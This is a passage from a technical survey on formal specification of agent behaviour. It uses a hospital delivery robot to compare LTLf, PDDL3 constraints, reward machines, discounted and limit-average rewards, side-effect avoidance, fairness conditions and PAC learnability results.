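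Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan develop this idea for reinforcement learning in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. For each norm, they write an LTLf formula that describes a violation, such as F ¬`cold`, and build a finite automaton that detects it. After detecting a warm step, the automaton returns to its previous state instead of staying in its accepting state as an ordinary automaton would, so it detects the next warm step as a new violation. The agent receives a penalty for each violation. If the norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for all of them minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each.

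In one test, a simulated merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it in one, must give up its goods. When the experimenters force the trained merchant to go to the market through a dangerous area, it gives up its goods there and still avoids the next dangerous area. Under a strict "always" rule, it would have no reason to do either once it had entered the first area.

Counting has drawbacks of its own:

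- Because of discounting, a warm step far in the future costs less than one now.
- Ten separate warm minutes cost about as much as a ten-minute spell, though perhaps only the long spell spoils the vaccine. Counting violations of the two-step reading would be closer to what the staff want.
- A penalty works like a price, so enough reward for deliveries can make a warm fridge worthwhile.

To prevent such trades, Neufeld and colleagues compute penalties large enough to put the norms ahead of the agent's other rewards. For one pair of conflicting norms on a small map, the computation took about two and a half hours. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a limit on weighted violations, so a policy that sometimes breaks a rule can still be acceptable.

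The experiment by Waldner and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether a planner forbids rule violations or only penalizes them. When the planner discarded every plan that it predicted would break a rule, the cube reached its goal in 66% of runs, and the arm obeyed the ban on the centre cell in about the same percentage. When the planner only added a penalty for each predicted violation, the cube reached its goal in 96% of runs, but the arm obeyed the ban in 45%.

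### Leaving everything else as it was

Staff who ask for medicine in ward A also expect the robot to maintain many conditions they never mention, such as the fridge being plugged in and the furniture being in its place. A goal formula does not cover these unstated conditions, because its truth value depends only on the values of its own propositions at each step of the trace. A plan in which the robot unplugs the fridge to charge itself can therefore satisfy the goal `med_A`. PDDL assumes that propositions stay the same unless an action changes them, but this does not prevent a plan from including actions that change them.

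Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, illustrate the problem with a robot that fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway. They propose two kinds of constraint:

- `dont-disturb(C)`: if C is true in the initial state, it must be true after every action of the plan.
- `restore(C)`: if C is true in the initial state, it must be true at the end of the plan, unless the goal requires it to be false.

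If C contains variables, the constraint applies separately to each object. For example, one `restore` constraint can require the robot to close every door that was closed at the start. For a single proposition such as `plugged_in`, LTLf can express `dont-disturb` as `plugged_in` → G `plugged_in`. Leaving aside the exception for the goal, `restore` is `plugged_in` → F(`Last` ∧ `plugged_in`).

The empty plan satisfies both constraints, so neither can make a problem unsolvable from the start, as `always` can. If the fridge is already unplugged when the robot arrives, the robot may leave it unplugged.

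Weld and Etzioni also rank the constraints against the goal. A robot should refuse an order that it can carry out only by violating a `dont-disturb` constraint, but it should carry out an order even if this leaves a mess that a `restore` constraint prohibits. Often it can carry out the order without violating the constraint. In their example, a program has to free up disk space, and a `dont-disturb` constraint protects files that have no backup on tape. The program can copy a file to tape and then delete it from the disk.

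For `restore`, Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up actions, dropping any clean-up that proves impossible. The first stage may therefore choose an action that makes an irreversible mess even when a cleaner alternative exists. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, and one reason they give is that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

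Both constraints assume that the agent is the only cause of change, so they do not cover a nurse who leaves the fridge open. Weld and Etzioni consider extending them to damage caused by other people, but they expect users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might tidy up while somebody is still working, or spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent and neglect useful jobs.

Somebody still has to list the conditions to protect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, looks for ways to avoid writing this list. It defines a *side effect* as any change the plan causes that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The simplest remedy is to choose a plan that leaves the fewest propositions changed. But unless the modeller gives the propositions different weights, this treats a robot parked in a new place as being as bad as an unplugged fridge. If other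 people are also acting, penalising all change could even lead the robot to undo their work.

Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure side effects by their impact on other agents. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could achieve some goal before the plan but not afterwards. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily squares. Driving straight to the factory cuts off a beaver from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones reduces the blocked goals from three to one. The raccoon then needs a new route to the fountain, which Klassen and colleagues count separately as a *policy side effect*.

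They show how to translate the search for such plans into ordinary planning with action costs. Instead of listing conditions to protect, the user must provide the goals that other agents may have, and can weight them by probability or importance. The approach assumes the other agent acts only after the robot has finished.

All these methods can protect only what the model describes. Klassen and colleagues note that people usually design symbolic planning models by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, regard some incompleteness in models as inevitable. If the hospital's model has no proposition for the fridge's plug, the planner cannot count unplugging the fridge as a side effect.

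## Reward machines and the effect of discounting

A penalty for every warm step works because each warm step is bad by itself. Other instructions concern how steps relate to each other, and a Markov reward often cannot express them because it depends only on the latest step. Reward machines solve this problem by adding memory, but no amount of memory can solve the separate problem that discounting causes.

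### Newspapers in one ward, tea in the other

Every morning the robot visits ward A and then ward B, and in each it can offer either newspapers or tea. The staff want one ward to get newspapers and the other to get tea, but they do not mind which ward gets which. The state includes only the robot's location, so a policy that depends only on the state has to fix one offer for each ward. Let a_N and a_T be the rewards for newspapers and tea in ward A, and let b_N and b_T be the corresponding discounted rewards in ward B.

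| Ward A | Ward B | Value of the policy | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| newspapers | tea | a_N + b_T | yes |
| tea | newspapers | a_T + b_N | yes |
| newspapers | newspapers | a_N + b_N | no |
| tea | tea | a_T + b_T | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a_N + a_T + b_N + b_T, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both of the others. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four are optimal. Changing gamma does not help, because it only rescales b_N and b_T. Abel and colleagues give a task of this form, with two states and two actions, as an example that no Markov reward can express. They compare it to the logical function XOR (exclusive or).

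Whether a Markov reward can express a task also depends on whether the acceptable policies must all be optimal or only better than the unacceptable ones. Suppose instead that the staff want newspapers in at least one ward, so that only "tea in both" is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for each ward that gets newspapers ranks the three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one. But no Markov reward makes exactly those three optimal, because making them equally good would again make the fourth just as good. In experiments with random tasks, Abel and colleagues found that Markov rewards could express fewer tasks when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

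The XOR task is difficult only because the right offer in ward B depends on what the robot did in ward A. If something records the first offer, a reward of 1 for making the other offer in ward B is enough.

### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to represent rewards that depend on history. A reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set of memory states
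- a start state, which is one of them
- a transition rule, which determines the next memory state from the current one and the propositions that are true after the latest step
- a reward rule, which determines the reward for that step.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) defines a more general version in which propositions can also describe the latest action and the state before it. "The robot has just offered tea" can therefore be a proposition, and so can "the robot has just rammed the door", which PDDL3 constraints cannot refer to without an extra memory proposition.

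The instruction "collect the medicine, then deliver it to ward A, and never enter the isolation ward" needs four memory states: "to collect", "to deliver", "done" and "failed". The machine starts in "to collect" and changes its memory state in four cases:

| Memory state | True after the latest step | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| to collect | `at_iso` | failed | 0 |
| to collect | `holding`, but not `at_iso` | to deliver | 0 |
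| to deliver | `at_iso` | failed | 0 |
| to deliver | `med_A`, but not `at_iso` | done | 1 |

In all other cases the memory state stays the same and the reward is 0. The run ends in "done" or "failed". On the route through the corridor, the machine processes the trace as follows:

| Step | Robot | True propositions | Memory state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | waits in the pharmacy | none | to collect | none |
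| 1 | picks up the medicine | `holding` | to deliver | 0 |
| 2 | drives to the corridor | `holding` | to deliver | 0 |
| 3 | drives to ward A | `holding`, `at_A` | to deliver | 0 |
| 4 | puts the medicine down | `at_A`, `med_A` | done | 1 |

With gamma at 0.99, a reward four steps away is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. If the robot goes through the isolation ward instead, `at_iso` becomes true at step 2. The machine then moves to "failed", and the run is worth 0.

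### Turning the memory into part of the state

Ordinary learning algorithms are designed for a Markov reward. The *product construction* provides one by treating each pair of an environment state and a memory state as a single state. A floor with 1,000 states and a machine with 4 memory states give a product with 4,000 states.

Suppose the robot is in the pair (s, u) and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state s′ with its usual probabilities. The machine then reads the propositions and determines the new memory state u′ and the reward. This reward depends only on the latest step between pairs, so it is Markov in the product. The learner does not need to know any transition probabilities, because a program can run the machine alongside the robot. Alur and colleagues point out that each policy in the product has the same value as the corresponding policy with memory in the original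 environment, so the best policies match too.

One common algorithm, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total discounted reward that follows if the robot takes action a in the pair (s, u). After each step with reward r, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′).

The resulting policy can choose different actions in the same place. In the corridor, it can send the robot to the pharmacy if the memory state is "to collect" and to ward A if the state is "to deliver".

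Because the program has the machine's rules, it can also learn about several memory states from one step. If the robot drives from the corridor to ward A without the medicine, the program can work out what the same move would have led to in each of the other memory states, and update those estimates too. Camacho and colleagues tested a version of this idea in two grid worlds and in a box of moving coloured balls, and it learned much faster than plain Q-learning on the product.

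They also tried *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide the learner without changing which policies are optimal. It sped up learning in the grid worlds but not in the box of balls. One of their machines has the same shape as the medicine machine, with gamma at 0.9. In the hospital example, the shaped machine would give 0.9 for entering the isolation ward at the first step, which appears to reward breaking the rule. But waiting forever gives 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. Collecting the medicine gives 0 and delivering it then gives 2, so delivery without delay is still the best policy. Shaping has raised the value of every policy by 0.9. The individual rewards of a reward machine can therefore be a poor guide to its goal, because only the totals determine how policies rank.

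### From formulas to machines

Writing a machine by hand is slow, and Camacho and colleagues show how to generate one from formulas. The user lists pairs of a reward and a formula, and the machine pays each reward whenever the trace so far satisfies its formula. The translation has two steps:

1. Turn each formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy it.
2. Run all the automata side by side. A memory state of the machine records the current state of every automaton, and the payment after each step is the sum of the rewards whose automata are in an accepting state.

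Combining three automata with 4 states each gives a machine with at most 64 memory states. Translating the formulas into automata in the first place can take much more computation, because the size of the automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Camacho and colleagues note that translation tools nevertheless work well in practice.

The phrase "whenever the trace so far satisfies its formula" can surprise users. With a reward of 1, the formula F `med_A` pays at every step from delivery onwards, because every longer trace satisfies it too. To pay only once, the user can write

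¬`med_A` U (`med_A` ∧ `Last`),

which is true only of a trace that ends at the moment of delivery. Adding ∧ G ¬`at_iso` covers the rest of the instruction, because the robot cannot deliver the medicine without collecting it. Camacho and colleagues add a similar condition to their own example, in which a robot brings coffee to an office, so that it cannot earn the reward twice.

The same translation works for any notation that describes regular languages, including regular expressions, LDLf and versions of LTL with past operators. A reward machine can therefore reward taking a tablet every second day, which LTLf cannot express. Conversely, the finite traces after which a machine gives a particular reward always form a regular language. *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, describes extensions with counters or stacks that can recognise non-regular languages.

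### Why discounting changes "eventually"

Suppose the robot has the medicine and can reach ward A in two ways. It can use a door, which gets it there in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams and traps it permanently. Or it can wait for a lift, which comes with probability 0.001 at each step and takes it to the ward. The lift takes 1,000 steps to come on average, but it eventually comes with probability 1. If the goal is F `at_A`, the door has value 0.5 and the lift has value 1, so the robot should wait.

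Now let a reward machine pay 1 on arrival, with gamma at 0.99:

- door: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495
- lift: 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.99² + 0.001 × 0.999² × 0.99³ + … = 0.00099 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09.

The door scores much higher than the lift. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at every step that the run ends and nothing afterwards counts. Alur and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs. The lift's score of 0.09 is the probability that it comes before the run ends in this way. The machine therefore gives more reward for arriving sooner, although the formula is satisfied by arriving at any time.

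A higher gamma repairs this example, but a slower lift breaks it again:

| Gamma | Lift's chance per step | Door | Lift | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.495 | 0.09 | door |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | lift |
| 0.9999 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.09 | door |
| 0.999999 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | lift |

The lift scores higher only if its chance per step exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is close to 1 − γ. A designer who knows this chance can choose γ accordingly, but a learning agent doesn't know it at the start. Alur and colleagues review several earlier translations from LTL to rewards that have the same weakness. Each is correct once some parameter, such as γ, is high enough, but the required value depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

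As mentioned earlier, Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine avoids this problem in general. Their argument, applied to the door and the lift, has four steps:

1. Suppose some machine always makes the best policy the one most likely to reach ward A. Consider a hospital where the door always works and the lift never comes. Only the door leads to ward A, so the machine must give the door a higher total than waiting forever. Call the difference ε.
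2. Because of discounting, there is some step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth only a small fraction of ε.
3. Now let the lift come with such a small probability per step that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The expected total for the lift is then almost the same as for waiting forever, whatever the machine pays on arrival.
4. Finally, let the door fail very rarely. Its expected total hardly drops, so the door still scores higher. But it now leads to ward A with probability slightly below 1, while the lift does so with probability 1.

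The proof does not rely on the machine having finitely many memory states. It also applies to rewards that depend on the entire history, so more memory would not help.

Whether this is a defect depends on the intention. Staff who need the medicine today would rather risk the door than wait 1,000 steps, and for them the discounted machine may be the better description. Discounting is harder to defend when the intention is that something should never happen. Suppose the robot can park beside a swinging door that pushes it into the isolation ward with probability 0.001 at each step, or drive past the door once, with a 0.5 chance of being pushed in, and then park in a room with no risk. If the machine gives a reward of −1 for entering the ward, the scores are the same as before with a minus sign: −0.09 for parking beside the door and −0.495 for driving past. Parking beside the door therefore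 scores higher, even though the robot is then certain to end up in the ward eventually. Alur and colleagues note that their proof also applies to safety goals of this kind.

Some guarantees still hold for discounted machines, but they are narrower than they may sound. Alechina and Logan's slides state that if a machine gives reward only when the robot completes an LTLf task, any optimal policy satisfies the task, provided this is possible. That is true if every action has a predictable result. In the example with gamma at 0.99, however, the optimal policy takes the door and fails half the time, although waiting for the lift would succeed with probability 1. The slides also suggest a reward of minus infinity for violations. If every policy carries some risk of violation, all of them then have a value of minus infinity, so a policy with a 1% risk has the same value as one with a 99% risk.

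*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends reward machines to a logic with clock times and numerical measurements. It shows that a policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 if its expected return reaches the maximum of 1. The result gives no assurance when even the best policy has an expected return below 1.

### Long-run averages

Limit-average rewards avoid the problem because they give no extra weight to early steps. The value of a run is the limit of its average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity.

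Alur and colleagues show that a machine with two memory states is then enough for "reach ward A". It gives a reward of 0 per step before the robot arrives and 1 per step forever afterwards. If the lift comes at step 1,000, the average reward is 0.5 over the first 2,000 steps and 0.999 over the first million, approaching 1. If the door traps the robot, the average stays at 0. The expected values are therefore 0.5 for the door and 1 for the lift, which equal the probabilities of reaching the ward. For "never enter the isolation ward", the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot enters and 0 afterwards. Parking beside the swinging door then scores 0, and driving past it scores 0.5.

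For both goals, the value equals the probability of success for every policy in every environment. The machine therefore ranks policies in the same order as the formula, and the designer has no parameter to tune.

The discounted medicine machine ended the run at delivery, so its "never" covered only the time before that. A limit-average machine can extend the ban to the whole run. It gives a reward of 1 per step after delivery, but no further reward once the robot enters the isolation ward. The long-run average is then 0, regardless of any reward the robot received earlier.

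Rewards can still need memory when the goal is to maximise the average reward. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, show this with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. In the hospital version, a robot must leave its charger, visit ward A once, and then stay on the charger forever. With Markov rewards, the single visit has no effect on the long-run average, so the robot scores the same as one that never leaves the charger. A reward machine with the memory states "no visit", "one visit" and "more visits" solves this by giving a reward of 1 per step only in "one visit".

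With long-run averages, delay no longer affects the score. A robot that delivers the medicine after a million steps scores the same as one that delivers it at once. This matches the meaning of "eventually", but most nurses would not accept such a long delay. The designer can add a deadline by having the machine count to 10 and give a reward of 1 per step after a delivery within 10 steps, 0.5 per step after a later delivery, and 0 otherwise. Goals that must come true again and again cause further difficulties, even with long-run averages.

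### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

The ranking of reward machines below LTL in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* is too simple, as two examples show.

**LTL can express a ranking that no discounted reward machine can.** Suppose the robot is on its charger, and at each step it drives to ward A with probability x, arriving immediately, or otherwise stays put. The formula F `at_A` gives value 1 to every policy with x above 0, because the robot will eventually drive, and value 0 to the policy with x = 0. A reward machine with the same ranking would have to give every policy with x above 0 the same value and the policy with x = 0 a lower one. This is impossible because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible. If x is tiny, the robot almost certainly stays on the charger until then, so the policy's value is close to that of never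 leaving. The example does not depend on unknown probabilities, since it uses a single hospital in which every action has a predictable result.

**A reward machine can express a ranking that no LTL formula can.** Suppose three fixed plans deliver the medicine at step 5, at step 20 and never, and the staff prefer them in that order. As explained earlier, no LTL formula can put all three in order, but a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for a delivery within 10 steps and 0.5 for a later one ranks them correctly, even with discounting.

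Subramani and colleagues also find that LTL and Markov limit-average rewards can each express something the other cannot. They conclude that none of the formalisms they compare is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

What a reward machine can express depends on which conditions its automaton can recognise and on how its rewards are added up, and the two are often conflated. On finite traces, the automaton can recognise every regular language, which is more than LTLf can express. On infinite traces, a reward machine can express "eventually" and "never" if its rewards are averaged over the long run, but not if they are discounted.

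### What a learner can guarantee

Discounting remains popular partly because it makes learning easier. Some efficient algorithms for discounted rewards have a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance and a failure probability. The algorithm then produces a policy that is worse than optimal by more than the tolerance only a limited number of times, except with the chosen failure probability. The limit depends on the tolerance, the failure probability, and the size of the environment and the specification, but not on the transition probabilities.

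Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety goals. Their proof uses two environments that look the same to the learner. Suppose the robot can park in one of two places, each next to a swinging door. In hospital 1, the first door is harmless and the second pushes the robot into the isolation ward with probability 0.0001 per step. In hospital 2, the doors are the other way round. A robot that parks for good by the harmless door is safe forever, but one that parks by the other door is certain to be pushed into the ward eventually. After 1,000 steps of practice in either hospital, the probability that no door has ever pushed the robot is at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. In that case, the learner cannot tell which hospital it is in, so it cannot tell which parking place is safe. More practice does not solve the problem, because for any number of steps there is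 a pair of hospitals where the chance of a push is small enough that the learner will probably still see none.

With discounting, the same ignorance is almost harmless. At gamma 0.99, a penalty of 1 that comes with probability 0.0001 per step lowers the expected discounted return by only about 0.01, so both parking places are nearly optimal. Discounted rewards give very little weight to the distant future, which makes them learnable but also unable to express "never".

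*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that an LTL formula is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Deliver the medicine within 100 steps" is therefore learnable with this guarantee, but "deliver the medicine eventually" is not. If staff can accept a deadline, adding one to the second goal makes the guarantee possible.

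For the other formulas, a learner can still *converge in the limit*, meaning its policies approach the best possible value with probability 1. Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is possible for every LTL goal, which answered a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. Their algorithm translates the goal into a limit-average reward machine and then solves a series of discounted problems. Stage k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and an allowed failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. In the example of the door and the lift, the discount factor is high enough from stage 1,000 on. The learner cannot tell which stage is enough, because it does not know how often the lift comes.

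*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) avoids rewards altogether. Earlier work had shown that PAC learning becomes possible if the learner is given the smallest transition probability in the environment. The paper's algorithm doesn't need this value. At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, estimates a model from samples, and computes a policy with the tolerance and failure probability both set to 1/2ᵏ. If the lift comes with probability 0.001 per step, the assumption is correct from stage 10 on, since 1/1,024 is below 0.001. By then the tolerance is far smaller than the 0.5 difference between the lift and the door, so any policy within it is exactly optimal.

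With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. Le and colleagues' earlier theorem already states that all policies are optimal from some stage on, although Palasamudram and colleagues present their result as stronger. Their advance is to tie this stage to properties of the environment and to show in experiments on standard benchmarks that optimal policies emerge quickly. The method also covers LTL, because maximising the probability of satisfying a formula reduces to maximising the probability of reaching those states of a product from which a policy can satisfy it with probability 1.

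Both algorithms estimate transition probabilities, which takes a lot of memory. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm that doesn't need these estimates. Quasar is Q-learning without a discount factor, with the value fixed at 1 in goal states and at 0 in other states where a run ends. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, it stores on the order of 5,000 estimates, whereas a full model can contain up to 5 million transition probabilities. On a standard set of benchmarks, one version of Quasar always converged to the best value and needed far fewer samples than the best earlier method.

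The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on gamma being below 1. Chang and Bansal rely instead on the expected time until the run ends, so they must assume that no policy can keep the agent forever in a region where the run has not ended. Waiting for the lift satisfies this condition because the lift comes eventually, but a robot that can sit on its charger indefinitely violates it. A modeller can merge each such region into a single state, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible.

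## Fairness over time: never neglecting anyone, and equal shares

Instruction 4 asks the robot to keep returning to both wards, while instruction 5 asks it to serve them equally. A robot that visits ward A once for every hundred visits to ward B follows only instruction 4, and one that never leaves its charger follows only instruction 5, because neither ward gets a visit. LTL can express instruction 4 in a few symbols, but turning it into rewards is difficult. Instruction 5 requires counting, which none of the four languages can do without extra help.

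### Weak and strong fairness

In LTL, instruction 4 is GF `at_A` ∧ GF `at_B`. Two related conditions come from program verification, where many tasks share one processor and a scheduler decides which task runs next. *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) gives an LTL formula for each. A task is *enabled* when it can run.

- *Weak fairness*: if a task stays enabled from some point on, it eventually runs. The formula is G(G `enabled` → F `runs`).
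- *Strong fairness*: if a task is enabled infinitely often, it runs infinitely often. The formula is GF `enabled` → GF `runs`.

For the hospital, let `open_A` mean that the door to ward A is open, and suppose that the robot never visits ward A. Whether it has been unfair depends on the door:

| Door to ward A | Weak fairness | Strong fairness | GF `at_A` |
|---|---|---|---|
| always open | violated | violated | violated |
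| opens and closes forever | satisfied | violated | violated |
| jams shut for good | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Verifiers usually treat fairness as an assumption about the scheduler. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) calls strong fairness the stronger assumption because it excludes more runs from consideration. For the robot, fairness is a goal. Strong fairness seems reasonable here because the robot can still satisfy it if a door jams shut. But if the robot can lock the door itself, it can also satisfy GF `open_A` → GF `at_A` by locking ward A permanently.

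### Gaps that grow without limit

Like GF `cold` for the fridge, GF `at_A` sets no limit on delays. Suppose the robot stays away for 1 day after its first visit to ward A, 2 days after the second, 4 after the third, and so on. It then stays away for 512 days after the tenth visit, and the formula is still true.

A robot with a fixed amount of memory cannot behave like this in a hospital where nothing happens by chance, because its run eventually repeats itself. Even then, the repeated gap may be far too long. Staff can set a maximum. On the hospital floor, a round from ward A through the corridor to ward B and back takes 4 steps, and the formula

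G(`at_A` ∨ X `at_A` ∨ XX `at_A` ∨ XXX `at_A`)

requires a visit to ward A in every 4 consecutive states. An automaton can check this by counting the steps since the last visit.

A maximum gap also makes the instruction meaningful on finite traces, where GF `at_A` only means "end in ward A". If the LTLf formula uses weak next instead of X, it requires a visit only in stretches that fit entirely within the trace. PDDL3's `always-within` makes no exception for stretches cut off by the end of the trace, so using it for both wards would again require the robot to end in two places. To avoid this, a modeller can add a proposition `shift_over` and accept it in place of the last visit.

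Staff might also want a maximum gap without caring what it is:

| Requirement for ward A | A visit every 4 steps | A visit every 1,000 steps | Gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits never stop | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Some maximum gap exists | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| A visit at least every 4 steps | satisfied | violated | violated |

No LTL formula or other omega-regular condition can express the middle row. If one could, the traces with endless visits but no maximum gap between them would also form an omega-regular set. Every non-empty omega-regular set contains a trace that eventually repeats one block of states forever. But a repeating trace with endless visits has a maximum gap, so this set contains no such trace.

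### Why a reward for each round goes wrong

An obvious reward for instruction 4 is 1 for every completed round. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem with this reward, using the example of a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs across the direct path from A to B. The robot can reach B safely through D and C and return the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the shorter circuit. As with the door and the lift, discounting can favour the risky route because its rounds are shorter, even though the patrol then continues with probability 0.8 instead of 1.

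Long-run averages, which worked for "eventually" and "never", do not fix this. If each side of the square takes one step, a round takes 6 steps on the safe route and 4 on the short, risky one. The average reward is 1/6, or about 0.17, for the safe patrol and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 for the risky one. The average depends on how frequent the rounds are, whereas the formula requires only that they never stop.

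Hahn and colleagues propose *omega-regular reward machines*, in which the designer marks some transitions as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. It then maximises the discounted reward among the policies that do this. If the designer marks the transition that completes a round, the robot avoids the wire.

With this ordering, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in ward B and nothing in ward A, but must visit ward A infinitely often. With gamma at 0.99, staying in ward B forever would give a total discounted reward of 100, but it violates the first requirement. If the robot stays in ward B for 459 steps and then starts visiting ward A, it gets more than 99. Waiting longer always increases the total slightly, so the robot has an incentive to put off ward A for as long as possible.

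A learner can still come arbitrarily close to 100. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning on nine problems with up to 1,254 combined states and checked the learned values against exact calculations. Each problem took less than three minutes. But the method has two parameters whose required size depends on the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) combines omega-regular goals with long-run average rewards instead.

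### No fixed machine works in every hospital

A designer could also reward the robot for not neglecting ward A, instead of for each visit. For example, a limit-average machine could give 1 per step whenever the robot has visited ward A within the last 10 steps. Any patrol with gaps of at most 10 steps gets the full average of 1, but in a hospital where a round takes 1,000 steps, the patrol's average is 0.01. Suppose this hospital also has a shortcut that takes the robot to ward A permanently with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps it elsewhere. The shortcut's expected average is 0.9, so the robot earns more reward by taking it than by patrolling, even though the patrol satisfies GF `at_A` with probability 1 and the shortcut does so with probability 0.9.

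Alur and colleagues prove that every machine of this kind fails somewhere. For any limit-average reward machine that reads only propositions, there is an environment in which maximising its reward does not maximise the probability of GF b. With `at_A` as b, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose some machine works in every hospital. If the robot is in ward A at every step, the machine eventually repeats a cycle of memory states. The same happens if the robot is never there. Some hospital offers a choice between the two, so every cycle with constant presence must have a higher average reward than every cycle with constant absence. There are only finitely many such cycles, so there is a smallest difference between the two kinds. Call it ε.
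2. Now let the robot stay away while the machine goes round an absence cycle m times. The robot then visits ward A once, and further steps bring the machine back to the start of the cycle. (The proof chooses a cycle for which such a way back exists.) Repeating this forever satisfies GF `at_A`. But if m is large, the visit hardly changes the average, which stays at least ε/2 below that of constant presence.
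3. Finally, build a hospital with two options. One leads to constant presence with probability p, slightly below 1, and otherwise to a dead end. The other leads with certainty to the pattern of rare visits. If p is close enough to 1, the machine gives the first option a higher value, although the second is more likely to satisfy the formula.

Unlike the proof about discounting, this one relies on the machine having finitely many memory states.

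### A machine built for one floor plan

Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer who knows the environment's states and actions could do better. Le and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that such a designer can, for every omega-regular goal. Their translation uses the states, the actions, the labelling function and an automaton for the formula, but no transition probabilities. It produces a limit-average reward machine whose optimal policies maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are.

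The machine rewards the robot for following a *good circuit*, a set of combined states of the floor and the automaton with one prescribed action in each. A robot that takes these actions never leaves the set and keeps returning to every state in it, which satisfies the formula. For example, one good circuit goes from ward A to the corridor, to ward B, back to the corridor and to ward A again. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step on a good circuit, whether a round takes 4 steps or 1,000.

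The actions have to be fixed because the same region may also allow the robot to stand still. If the machine gave a reward of 1 per step anywhere in the region, waiting in the corridor forever would score as highly as patrolling.

Since the designer may not know which moves are possible, the machine records every transition the robot makes. Rewards start when the robot is on a good circuit within this record. They stop if the robot departs from the prescribed actions, and they can resume only after it discovers a new transition.

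The two theorems are compatible because Alur and colleagues start with any machine and construct a hospital whose gaps are too long for it, whereas Le and colleagues start with a floor plan and construct a machine with enough memory for it. Their machine also reads the robot's exact state and action, so it can distinguish a long patrol from neglect. It works for all door mechanisms on one floor, but another floor needs another machine, while the LTL formula is the same for every floor.

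With 6 places, 4 actions and an automaton with 2 memory states, there are 6 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 288 conceivable transitions, so there can be up to 2²⁸⁸ different records. But if the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more memory state than the automaton.

### Why finite memory cannot compare two counts

For instruction 5, we call a finite trace *balanced* if it contains the same number of visits to each ward. Suppose a finite automaton with n memory states accepts exactly the balanced traces.

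1. Consider n + 1 runs that end in the corridor after 0, 1, 2, …, n visits to ward A and none to ward B. There are more runs than memory states, so two of them, with different numbers i and j of visits, leave the automaton in the same state.
2. Extend both runs with the same i visits to ward B. From then on the automaton reads the same input from the same state, so it accepts both runs or neither.
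3. The first run is now balanced, with i visits to each ward. The second is not, because it has j visits to ward A and i to ward B. The automaton is therefore wrong about one of them.

This rules out LTLf and LDLf, because both express only regular languages. It also rules out PDDL3 without numbers, even with extra memory propositions, because these add only finitely many states. There is also no reward machine that gives a reward of 1 after all balanced traces and only those.

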